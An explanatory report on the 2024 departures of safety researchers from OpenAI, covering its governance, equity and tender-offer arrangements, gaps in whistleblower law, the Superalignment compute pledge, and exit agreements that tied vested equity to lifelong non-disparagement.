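# Safety-motivated departures and whistleblowing at OpenAI: what they changed

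## How OpenAI was governed and paid its staff, and what whistleblower law covered in 2024

In the first half of 2024, several safety researchers resigned from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and some of them criticised it in public. In May, journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between a lifelong promise not to criticise it and the equity they had already earned. In June, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, known as Right to Warn, asking for the freedom to tell the public about the risks they saw. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* traces legislators' and the press's first significant interest in AI whistleblowing to the news about OpenAI's exit contracts.

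Observers disagree about what these events achieved: whether OpenAI really changed its contracts, whether legislators closed the gaps in the law, whether the public learned more about the company's safety work, and whether later critics fared any better. Answering these questions requires knowing how things stood before the resignations began.

### The nonprofit board and the capped-profit company

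OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and that no existing legal form suited both the fundraising and the mission. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake, but capped what both could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. By 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion on capped terms without gaining a seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University.

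That board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, only directors without a stake could vote. Investors and employees all signed papers accepting that the mission came first, even at the expense of some or all of their own money. The operating agreement of the for-profit company, which the campaign Not For Private Gain quotes, placed the duty to the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit". (The arrangement lasted until October 2025. Since then, as OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out, a foundation has controlled a public benefit corporation in which all holders own ordinary stock.)

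On paper, a few people with no money at stake could overrule the company's executives. The board tried to do so on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors' work. OpenAI gave no example and mentioned no dispute over safety. Four directors remained after the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders without equity, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

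Staff and investors revolted, and Altman was chief executive again within days. Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part in the dismissal, and he and several other directors involved left the board. The board had real legal powers but could not use them against the combined opposition of staff and investors. Afterwards, an employee with a safety concern arguably had less reason to expect that the directors could act on it.

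### The promise to the Superalignment team

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) named Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, as its leaders and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it at very large scale. This would take a lot of computing power ("compute"), and the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

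The words "to date" tied the pledge to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would not grow as the company bought more chips. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article by Jeremy Kahn (2024), drew on six people familiar with the team's work. One said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first with the bulk in the final year. All six said that the team never received anything close to 20%, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between the quarterly budget rounds. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

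OpenAI disbanded the team, then about 25 people, in May 2024, about ten months into the pledge's four years. A back-loaded schedule could still have met the pledge at that point, but the refused requests make it hard to believe that OpenAI was following one. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after the board crisis, when Sutskever, the one person with the standing to argue for the team's budget, stopped coming to work. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

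All of these people spoke anonymously. Kahn reports that they feared for their jobs, for their vested equity, or for both.

### Profit participation units and tender offers

Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as equity. In 2024 this equity was profit participation units (PPUs), which Sherwood News describes as the company's substitute for the stock units and options usual in the technology industry. A PPU gave its holder a claim on OpenAI's future profits. The units vested over time, meaning that an employee earned them in instalments by staying in the job. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes a one-year wait before the first 25% of a package vested, which OpenAI dropped only in late 2025.

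Staff could not easily turn the units they had earned into money because OpenAI was a private company. Its units had no open market, and in 2024 it had no stock market flotation in view. According to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), staff could realise the units' value in the near term only through secondary sales. These were mainly tender offers, in which investors offer to buy units from many holders at one price. OpenAI decided when to hold a tender offer, who could take part and how much each person could sell. Holders had to wait for another round to sell any units they had left.

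By June 2024 OpenAI had held three rounds, in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024. The third, which overlapped with the board crisis and its aftermath, valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). An early employee's units could be worth millions.

Vested units were harder to sell after leaving the company. Former employees typically had to wait months longer than current staff to sell, and in at least two rounds they could sell no more than $2 million each, against $10 million for current staff. OpenAI told staff that it would try to hold about one tender offer a year. At that pace and under those limits, a former employee with $10 million in vested units would need about five years to sell them all, while a current employee could do so in one round. Former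 staff who had joined a competitor sold through separate private transactions. OpenAI explained internally that mixing the groups would delay sales for current staff, and that the law required it to give all sellers in a tender the same information, some of it commercially sensitive.

Two further terms gave the company wide discretion. Departing employees' paperwork made access to future sales depend on compliance with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". A document about Aestas, a company OpenAI had created to manage the offerings, allowed it to buy out a former employee's interest at any time for its "Fair Market Value". That phrase alarmed people who, when they received their units, had told the tax authorities that the fair market value was $0.

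OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or forced a repurchase at $0. It also said that all eligible current and former employees had received offers at the same price, regardless of what they had signed when they left. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over repurchases. CNBC's documents show that OpenAI had power over former staff, but not that the company used it. Still, the power alone gave someone with most of their wealth in PPUs a reason to stay on good terms with the company for years after leaving.

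OpenAI continued to use tender offers after the 2024 arrangement ended. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that about 400 current and former employees who had held their units for more than two years could sell them to the Japanese investor SoftBank. Calcalist reported that OpenAI was still a private company and still using such sales in August 2026.

### Secrecy, criticism and the right to sue

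Several contracts can keep a departing employee quiet. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise to keep certain information secret. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, even with true or public information. A former researcher bound only by an NDA could not publish an internal test result, but could say that the company's published safety policy was weak. A non-disparagement agreement would forbid that criticism.

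In a release of claims, the worker gives up the right to sue the employer over things that have already happened, usually in exchange for something such as severance pay. Employers sometimes add other terms. Mondaq describes a company that paid departing workers only if they signed a release declaring that they had filed no complaint against it with any federal agency. OpenAI's exit papers combined a general release with a non-disparagement clause and tied both to vested equity.

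A whistleblower, in the ordinary sense, is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone able to act on it. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming people for making such reports. In early 2024, most of the laws that an OpenAI employee might have relied on covered reports of illegal conduct but not reports of dangers that broke no law.

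### What the law protected in early 2024

No federal statute protected whistleblowers across the whole private sector. Congress had passed protections for particular industries, such as railways and food companies, but not for AI. The Institute for Law & AI therefore regards a state law, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, as the most important existing protection for employees of the leading AI companies, most of which are headquartered in California.

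California Labor Code *Section 1102.5* (2024) bars employers from retaliating against an employee who gives information to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. An employer that retaliates faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, on top of other remedies. The section does not list journalists or the public as protected recipients, and it exempts employers' measures to protect trade secrets.

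Federal securities law offered a second but narrow route. The whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (published by the US Department of Labor as *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*) applies to companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI was not such a company. Even at a publicly traded AI company, a whistleblower's report must concern securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

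The Dodd-Frank Act created the SEC's own whistleblower programme. According to the law firm Kramer Levin, it offers whistleblowers confidentiality, a right to sue over retaliation, and a monetary award if their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The programme's Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This expressly includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, according to the government's online text of the rule, the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*.

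This rule also applies to private companies. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced settled charges against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, whose separation agreements had required certain departing employees to waive any whistleblower award. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore have known before the events of 2024 that the SEC was examining private companies' separation agreements. The rule is still limited to securities law, so it would protect an employee who told the SEC that a company had deceived its investors about safety, but not one who told another agency that a model was dangerous.

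Some American laws did protect people who reported dangers even when no law had been broken. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) cites the statute for federal employees, which covers evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and the one for railway workers, which covers hazardous conditions reported in good faith. A law for federal contractors uses the same "substantial and specific" test. It might have helped some AI staff, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the test would be hard to meet when experts disagree about the likelihood and timing of AI risks.

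Apart from the statutes, an employee fired for raising a serious risk might sue under common law, which is made by judges, for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, as Gantt notes on a Harvard labour law blog. The outcome varies by state and by the facts, so even a good lawyer could seldom tell a client in advance whether a disclosure was safe. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but the employee learns whether a court will do so only after making the disclosure.

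The Institute for Law & AI gives an example of a danger that these laws missed. In the example, a company's internal tests show that a new model can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon, if they do a little work to get around its safeguards. The company releases the model anyway, and a member of the testing team wants to tell the government.

Section 1102.5 did not apply unless the release broke a law or regulation, and in early 2024 few laws governed the safety of AI models. The securities rules would help only if the company had also misled investors. The test results might well be trade secrets, and federal law grants immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials in confidence only when the disclosure reports a suspected violation of law. The employee would have only an uncertain common-law claim against an employer that might also control the sale of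 their equity.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, points out that a developer can release a model in breach of its published safety policy without violating any existing law. No AI statute required OpenAI to keep its 20% pledge to Superalignment. An employee who reported that the company was not keeping the pledge would have needed to show that OpenAI had broken some other law.

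## The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 and the reasons they gave

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers who had worked on safety, and many more safety staff resigned over the rest of the year. The reasons people gave varied, though the press often reported the departures as a single exodus. Some of the best-known people to leave did not criticise the company when they went. The table lists the main cases in rough order.

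| Name | Role | Date in 2024 | Manner of leaving | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher | April | OpenAI fired him | OpenAI: leaking. Aschenbrenner: in large part, a security memo he sent to the board |
| Pavel Izmailov | Reasoning researcher, earlier on the safety team | April | OpenAI fired him | OpenAI: leaking |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April | Resigned | Lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly |
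| William Saunders | Alignment and Superalignment researcher | Before mid-May | Resigned | Unease about how leaders made decisions on risk |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-head of Superalignment | 14 May | Resigned, then founded a company | A new research vision |
| Jan Leike | Co-head of Superalignment | 15 May | Resigned, then joined Anthropic | Disagreement with leaders over the company's priorities |
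| John Schulman | Co-founder | By August | Resigned, then joined Anthropic | More focus on safe AI, according to the press |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | 25 October | Resigned | Freedom to publish, and independence from the industry |

Kokotajlo, Saunders and Leike are the clearest cases of researchers leaving over safety. Each resigned because he had lost confidence in how OpenAI's leaders were handling the risks. Brundage's reasons were partly about safety policy and partly about his own work. Sutskever's and Schulman's departures are harder to classify. OpenAI fired two others, including Aschenbrenner, who maintains that he lost his job for raising a security concern.

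### The April firings

The Information first reported the firings, citing one person with knowledge of the situation. It could not establish what either man was alleged to have leaked. It described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. Izmailov had by then moved to research on reasoning, and the report does not connect his dismissal to a safety concern.

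Aschenbrenner gave his side in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published in June. In 2023 he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its most important algorithms. He showed it to some colleagues and a few leaders, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The directors apparently pressed the company's leaders about security, and the leaders were unhappy with him. Human resources gave him a formal warning, and he recalls someone there telling him that it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

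OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner months later. By his account, a company lawyer first asked him about his views on AGI, whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to OpenAI, and what he had been doing during the board crisis. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return. OpenAI then searched his files and found the document it called a leak, which was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. Aschenbrenner said staff did this all the time, and that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sharing it.

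When he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He replied that the company had already published a four-year planning horizon. That horizon, from the Superalignment announcement, was a target for solving a research problem rather than a forecast of when AGI would arrive. Even so, the line was hardly confidential enough to justify firing someone. OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming in the investigation, because he had not at first remembered whom he had sent the document to, and objected to how he had discussed policy with outsiders.

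OpenAI had not responded by the time Transformer published *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns the employee had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". Her statement appears in The Star's syndicated copy of the Times report, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

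Both sides therefore treat the alleged leak as the main reason for the dismissal, and Aschenbrenner admits sharing the document. They disagree about whether the memo contributed. He says OpenAI told him outright that he would only have been warned about the document if he had not already been warned about the memo. His account is detailed, and he concedes that he annoyed people and could have been more diplomatic, while OpenAI's denial is one sentence long. But he is describing his own dismissal, and the details of what people said to him in those meetings rest on his word. The memo plausibly contributed, but this has not been established.

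The security incident took place in early 2023, when, the Star reported, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its AI designs from an employee forum, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been taken and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner had alluded to the breach in his interview, about a month before the newspaper published the details.

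He could speak freely partly because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, turning down the close to $1 million in equity it offered in return. About two months after the firing, he published a widely read essay on the future of AI. According to Fortune (2025), he turned the essay into the investment thesis for a hedge fund.

### Three resignations over safety

Saunders had spent three years on the Alignment and Superalignment teams. In an essay published after he left, he writes that he saw warning signs in OpenAI's leadership and in its decisions about current models, and felt that those in power ignored his ideas. The essay gives principles for when it is right to take risks with a dangerous technology. He began to think about them during an internal discussion of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities in its models and deciding what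 to do about them. The framework's highest risk level, "Critical", covered systems that could endanger humanity as a whole, for example by creating a new biological threat capable of killing millions. The first draft did not commit OpenAI to withholding a system that it knew to be at this level. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether one might want to release such a system anyway in some situations.

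Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit not to release systems at the "High" or "Critical" level until it had reduced the risk. OpenAI agreed, and Saunders credits it for doing so. He remained uneasy that the chief executive would be the main judge of whether a system was safe enough and could override the internal advisory group. After the board crisis, he lost trust in the old board's ability to govern and in the good faith of the company's leaders. He writes that many, perhaps all, of the people who spoke up in the discussion about the release commitment have since left.

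Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022, told Vox in a remark quoted by Kahn that he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly. His doubts began before the board crisis, and the removal of three safety-minded directors confirmed them. He refused to sign the exit agreement.

Leike at first posted only "I resigned", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Two days later, on 17 May, he explained in a series of posts on X that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Goldman (2024) quotes the end of the thread, where he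 urged OpenAI's employees to change the company's culture and told them he was counting on them.

The complaint about computing power has the most support of these, because it matches what Kahn's anonymous sources said about the 20% pledge. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team it could not have extra chips, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither executive responded to Kahn. The team published some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas. Aschenbrenner, a former member speaking under his own name, told Patel that OpenAI had decided not to keep the commitment, which had drawn many recruits to the team. He mentioned press coverage of the pledge in the same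 answer, so his remark may not be fully independent of that reporting.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep improving, and described an approach that relied on rigorously testing the models then in development and gave much less weight to theoretical work on future ones. This is a legitimate but disputed scientific position. Someone who held it could have thought Superalignment's research a poor use of chips, but it does not explain why OpenAI had publicly promised the chips ten months earlier.

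### Quiet exits and moves to competitors

Sutskever left on good terms, at least in public. In his departure announcement, reported by Fortune (2024), he called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous". A month later he had started a new company, Safe Superintelligence. He testified in October 2025 that he had left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*.

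Sutskever's farewell did not mention his serious complaint about OpenAI's leadership. He testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", as Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported. Geoffrey Hinton, a former collaborator outside the company, explained the conflict in June 2024 by saying that people like Sutskever wanted significant resources spent on safety, and people like Altman, interested in profits, did not (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever's case shows that a friendly goodbye is weak evidence that someone had no concerns, but it does not follow that everyone who left quietly had them.

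*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Sutskever and Schulman both left to concentrate more on safe AI, but quotes no statement from Schulman. Schulman and Leike both went to Anthropic, a direct competitor in building frontier models. Someone might make that move because they thought OpenAI careless, or simply because they preferred another employer. Leike's public criticism of OpenAI makes clear that he thought it careless.

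Meyer also counts Murati, who left in the autumn, in a run of resignations often connected to OpenAI's changing stance on safety, but she fits that list poorly. She often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side, and by Kahn's account she helped decide to refuse Superalignment its chips. Suchir Balaji resigned in protest in August, mainly because he had concluded that OpenAI broke copyright law by training its models on other people's work. Lilian Weng, another senior safety researcher, also left during the year.

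### Brundage and the limits on publishing

Brundage had worked at OpenAI for more than six years, first in policy research and then as head of the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. He gave several reasons for leaving in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He lacked time for research he thought important. He wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, than an employee can be. He had also already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do.

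Of Miles Brundage's reasons for leaving, the limits on publishing drew the most attention. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. He had not always agreed with the company's position on reviewing publications. He thought it reasonable for an AI company to set some limits, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but for him the constraints had "become too much".

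Meyer's summary of Brundage's post, that OpenAI had put increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research, is stronger than Brundage's own wording. Brundage did not name a paper that the company had blocked or altered. Altman and others had commented on drafts of the post, and Brundage still recommended OpenAI as a place to work. Obsolete's *End of an Era* finds hints of larger frustrations in the post. Meyer suggests a more ordinary grievance: OpenAI had hired senior policy staff above or alongside Brundage, his job had narrowed, and he was about to lose his economics group to the new chief economist. Brundage did not respond to Meyer's questions, and this explanation remains a guess.

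Kokotajlo had made a similar but harsher complaint two months earlier. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. Two people from policy and governance roles had now reported pressure on publication, which makes it more likely that the pressure was real. Neither said how strong it was or which findings it kept from the public.

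OpenAI wished Brundage well and said it was excited to follow his work. It offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to do so.

### The closure of two teams

OpenAI disbanded Superalignment after Leike's resignation and reassigned the remaining members within the company. That August, Kokotajlo acknowledged that some had gone to teams where they could continue similar projects. In the same month that it disbanded the team, OpenAI announced a safety and security committee to make recommendations on critical decisions across its projects.

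The AGI Readiness team closed in October, when Brundage left. Its economic research group moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and OpenAI spread the other members among other teams. Brundage was arranging to hand some projects to a new Mission Alignment team under Josh Achiam. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on frontier policy at OpenAI for over three years, left afterwards. She told colleagues that with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she could pursue the mission better from outside. In May 2026 she testified for Musk's side. Piedmont Exedra lists her among three witnesses whose evidence suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

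In both cases most of the people kept their jobs and some of the work continued, but OpenAI lost a group with its own leader. Superalignment also had a public claim on a share of the company's computing power. A researcher who moves to a product team may do the same experiments but has nobody at the top whose job is to argue for that work. The reorganisations continued after 2024, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, calls a departure in July 2026 the latest in a long line.

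### Kokotajlo's estimate

The only overall figure for the departures comes from Kokotajlo. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August 2024, a loss of some 14 people, or 47%. He described the departures as steady but uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up".

The estimate is Kokotajlo's own. He had left in April, so he presumably relied on former colleagues for the later months, and the article neither gives a full list nor defines who counted as an AGI safety researcher. Still, the public record makes the number believable. Goldman's article names ten people who left: Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Adding Kokotajlo, Saunders and Aschenbrenner makes 13. OpenAI told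 Goldman it was proud of its safety record but gave no count of its own.

The figure does not show why the researchers left. Kokotajlo suspected that the others shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unready for it, but said he could not speak for all of them. Competitors were eager to hire such researchers at the time, and there is no ordinary turnover rate to compare the figure with, either for OpenAI's other researchers or for similar teams elsewhere. The count excludes staff who worked on the safety of current products, and it is unclear whether it accounts for new recruits.

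Later accounts exaggerated the number. Meyer wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had gone, omitting the restriction to AGI safety, and Obsolete changed "nearly half" to more than half. Obsolete also reported that OpenAI had grown by almost 1,000 employees in under a year, to 1,700. By those totals, AGI safety researchers fell from about 4% of the company to about 1%, and most of that drop would have happened through hiring in other parts of the company even if nobody had left.

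In 2023, OpenAI told the public that controlling superhuman AI was a very important unsolved problem. By that standard, losing nearly half of the people working on it in a few months was a serious setback. The loss would matter less if the danger from AGI were overhyped. Goldman cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the prominent scientists who held that view and wanted attention on nearer problems.

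### Which claims an outsider could check

Much of what the departing researchers said was judgement. The complaint about "shiny products" was an opinion about OpenAI's culture that no document could prove or refute. Brundage's most quoted line, that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, was also a judgement. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute it, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a separate question.

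A few claims were specific. Leike's complaint about computing power could be compared with a published number, and OpenAI could have answered it by releasing the team's allocation. Aschenbrenner described a memo, a formal warning and a security breach, and the New York Times confirmed the breach. Saunders was the most precise about how decisions were made. Anyone could check who made the final decision on a release by reading the published Preparedness Framework, but only insiders could confirm what the first draft had left out.

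None of the safety researchers said they left because OpenAI had broken the law. Balaji did, but his allegation was about copyright. Whistleblower laws that protected reports of illegal conduct would therefore have done little for most of the researchers, even if they had taken the same complaints to a regulator.

They also had reasons to be vague. They had a duty to keep OpenAI's technology confidential, and many had friends still working there. Saunders had meant to leave more or less silently, to avoid making trouble for colleagues who thought it worth staying. He changed his mind when he saw the agreement OpenAI wanted him to sign.

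## The exit agreements that put earned equity at risk

The agreement that Saunders saw was a general release, which OpenAI sent to departing staff with a termination letter. The letter set a deadline for signing, and the release contained the promise not to criticise the company. The operating agreement of Aestas, the holding company for staff equity, gave OpenAI the power to cancel the units of anyone who refused to sign.

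### The termination letter

When an employee resigned, OpenAI (2024) confirmed it in a mostly routine letter. The employee had to return the company laptop, health insurance would run to the end of the month, and units would stop vesting on the last day of work. One sentence required anyone with vested units, which they had already earned, to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".

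The letter cited the agreements under which the employee had first received the units, so OpenAI was treating the condition as one the employee had already accepted. The letter also made the employee a "Withdrawn Member" of the holding company, who still had a claim on profits but could not vote or inspect the books. The 60 days ran from this change of status.

Two people signed the letter for OpenAI: Diane Yoon, the vice-president of people, and Jason Kwon, whose title on it was general counsel.

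### The general release

OpenAI's release offered no severance pay. The only benefit its first clause gave the employee was keeping units that had already vested. In return, the employee waived every legal claim against OpenAI that a person can lawfully waive, including whistleblowing and retaliation claims.

In clause 14, the non-disparagement agreement, the employee promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. The clause made no exception for true statements. It also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, affiliates and equity holders, so criticizing an executive or an investor could breach it. The clause had no end date, so it bound the signer for life.

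A signer could still give information to a state or federal agency, obey a court order, and exercise rights under federal labour law that nobody can sign away. But anyone ordered to speak had to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly. The release also required employees to give up any money they might receive if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. This requirement resembles the waiver for which the SEC had penalised Monolith Resources the year before. A complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements soon followed.

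Clause 10 made the terms of the release secret "now and forever". The employee could discuss them only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, and was liable if any of those people told someone else. Former employees could not explain that a contract prevented them from commenting, so outsiders could easily mistake their silence for contentment. Departing staff also had no safe way to ask people who had already left what happened if they had objected to the terms.

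If a signer broke these promises, OpenAI could claim damages with no cap, seek an injunction, and recover the equity and its legal fees. Disputes over the release would go to a private arbitrator in San Francisco instead of a court, and the loser would normally pay the winner's lawyers.

The termination letter gave employees 60 days to sign a release, but the release itself became void if they didn't sign it within seven. In a second report on the agreements, Vox described two cases in which the papers expired after a week. When one employee asked for another week to review them, OpenAI replied that it needed the signature within seven days. It told another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Most former employees gave in and signed. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, signed the release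 for OpenAI.

### The holding company's powers

Section 7.5 of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the penalty for missing the 60-day deadline. If a departing member did not deliver a general release in time, the member's units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero", effective from the day of departure. The member would also have to repay any distributions received since then.

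This section described the release only as a release of legal claims and did not mention criticism of the company. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which gave OpenAI control over its wording. The agreement listed a few rights that the release could not reduce, such as the rights to indemnification and certain overdue payments, but freedom to criticise OpenAI was not among them. An employee who read the equity papers closely could reasonably have expected to sign an ordinary waiver of claims, and would have learned about the other terms only on leaving.

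A separate provision allowed the company to cancel vested units at its "sole and absolute discretion". It applied only to members whom the company had removed on particular grounds, not to any employee whom the company terminated, as Vox described it. Losing one's job was not by itself a ground. One ground was the company's good-faith finding that a person's continued membership would be materially adverse to its interests, which executives could sincerely conclude about an outspoken critic. It is unclear whether they could use the provision against someone who had already left and so was no longer a member.

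The agreement also gave control over tender offers to the holding company's manager, an OpenAI entity. Members could not transfer units without the company's consent, and the manager did not have to invite every holder to a sale. OpenAI could therefore prevent a former employee from selling their units.

Sam Altman signed the agreement three times on 10 April 2023, once for the manager and twice on behalf of the members, for whom the same OpenAI entity held a power of attorney.

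### An invented example

Business Insider put a typical OpenAI pay package at a $300,000 salary plus about $500,000 a year in PPUs. Four years of such grants would be worth about $2 million if the company's value stayed the same.

Suppose a researcher leaves OpenAI with $2 million in vested units and wants to publish an article arguing, from public information alone, that the company's safety policy is too weak. (The person and the odds below are invented.)

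| What happens | Vested units | Money from selling them | The article |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher signs | $2 million | Up to $2 million, over one or more tender offers | Could breach the agreement and cost the researcher the equity, damages and legal fees |
| The researcher refuses, and OpenAI cancels the units | None | None | Free to publish |
| The researcher refuses, and OpenAI bars them from tender offers | $2 million on paper | None for as long as the bar lasts | Free to publish |

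The researcher does not know what OpenAI would do if they refused. Suppose they see a 90% chance that it would do nothing and a 10% chance that it would cancel all their units, worth $2 million. Refusing then has an expected cost of $200,000, though the risk would feel worse than that to someone with most of their savings in the units. The article would earn them little or nothing, and any good it did would mostly benefit the public.

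So the researcher has a strong reason to sign, even though OpenAI probably would not cancel their units if they refused. Once they have signed, there is no refusal to punish, so a company could run this system for years and silence nearly everyone without ever cancelling a unit. A researcher who sold every unit would still be bound by the promise to stay silent.

The third row of the table resembles the case of one former employee who declined to sign and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned him in new papers that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". As Vox pointed out, OpenAI could exclude people this way and still truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's equity.

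Not everyone who signed made this kind of calculation. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, drew detailed replies from former staff. One was Beth Barnes, who headed research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. She was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity or stop her from selling it. Fear of a financial penalty had not affected her decisions, as far as she could recall, and she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She said that signing had probably had some effect, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements.

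Barnes thought that confidentiality agreements and the informal power of AI companies, for example to make life harder for a critic's colleagues, did more to discourage criticism. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, wrote that some signers may have felt quite constrained while others never noticed the clause. The threat to equity was therefore one of several pressures, and it probably mattered most to people who had read the papers closely and still had a lot of money in units.

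### Kokotajlo's refusal and the first Vox report

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He explained online that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he was not yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining. He estimated that the units he was giving up had made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Wikipedia's article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* puts their value at about $2 million.

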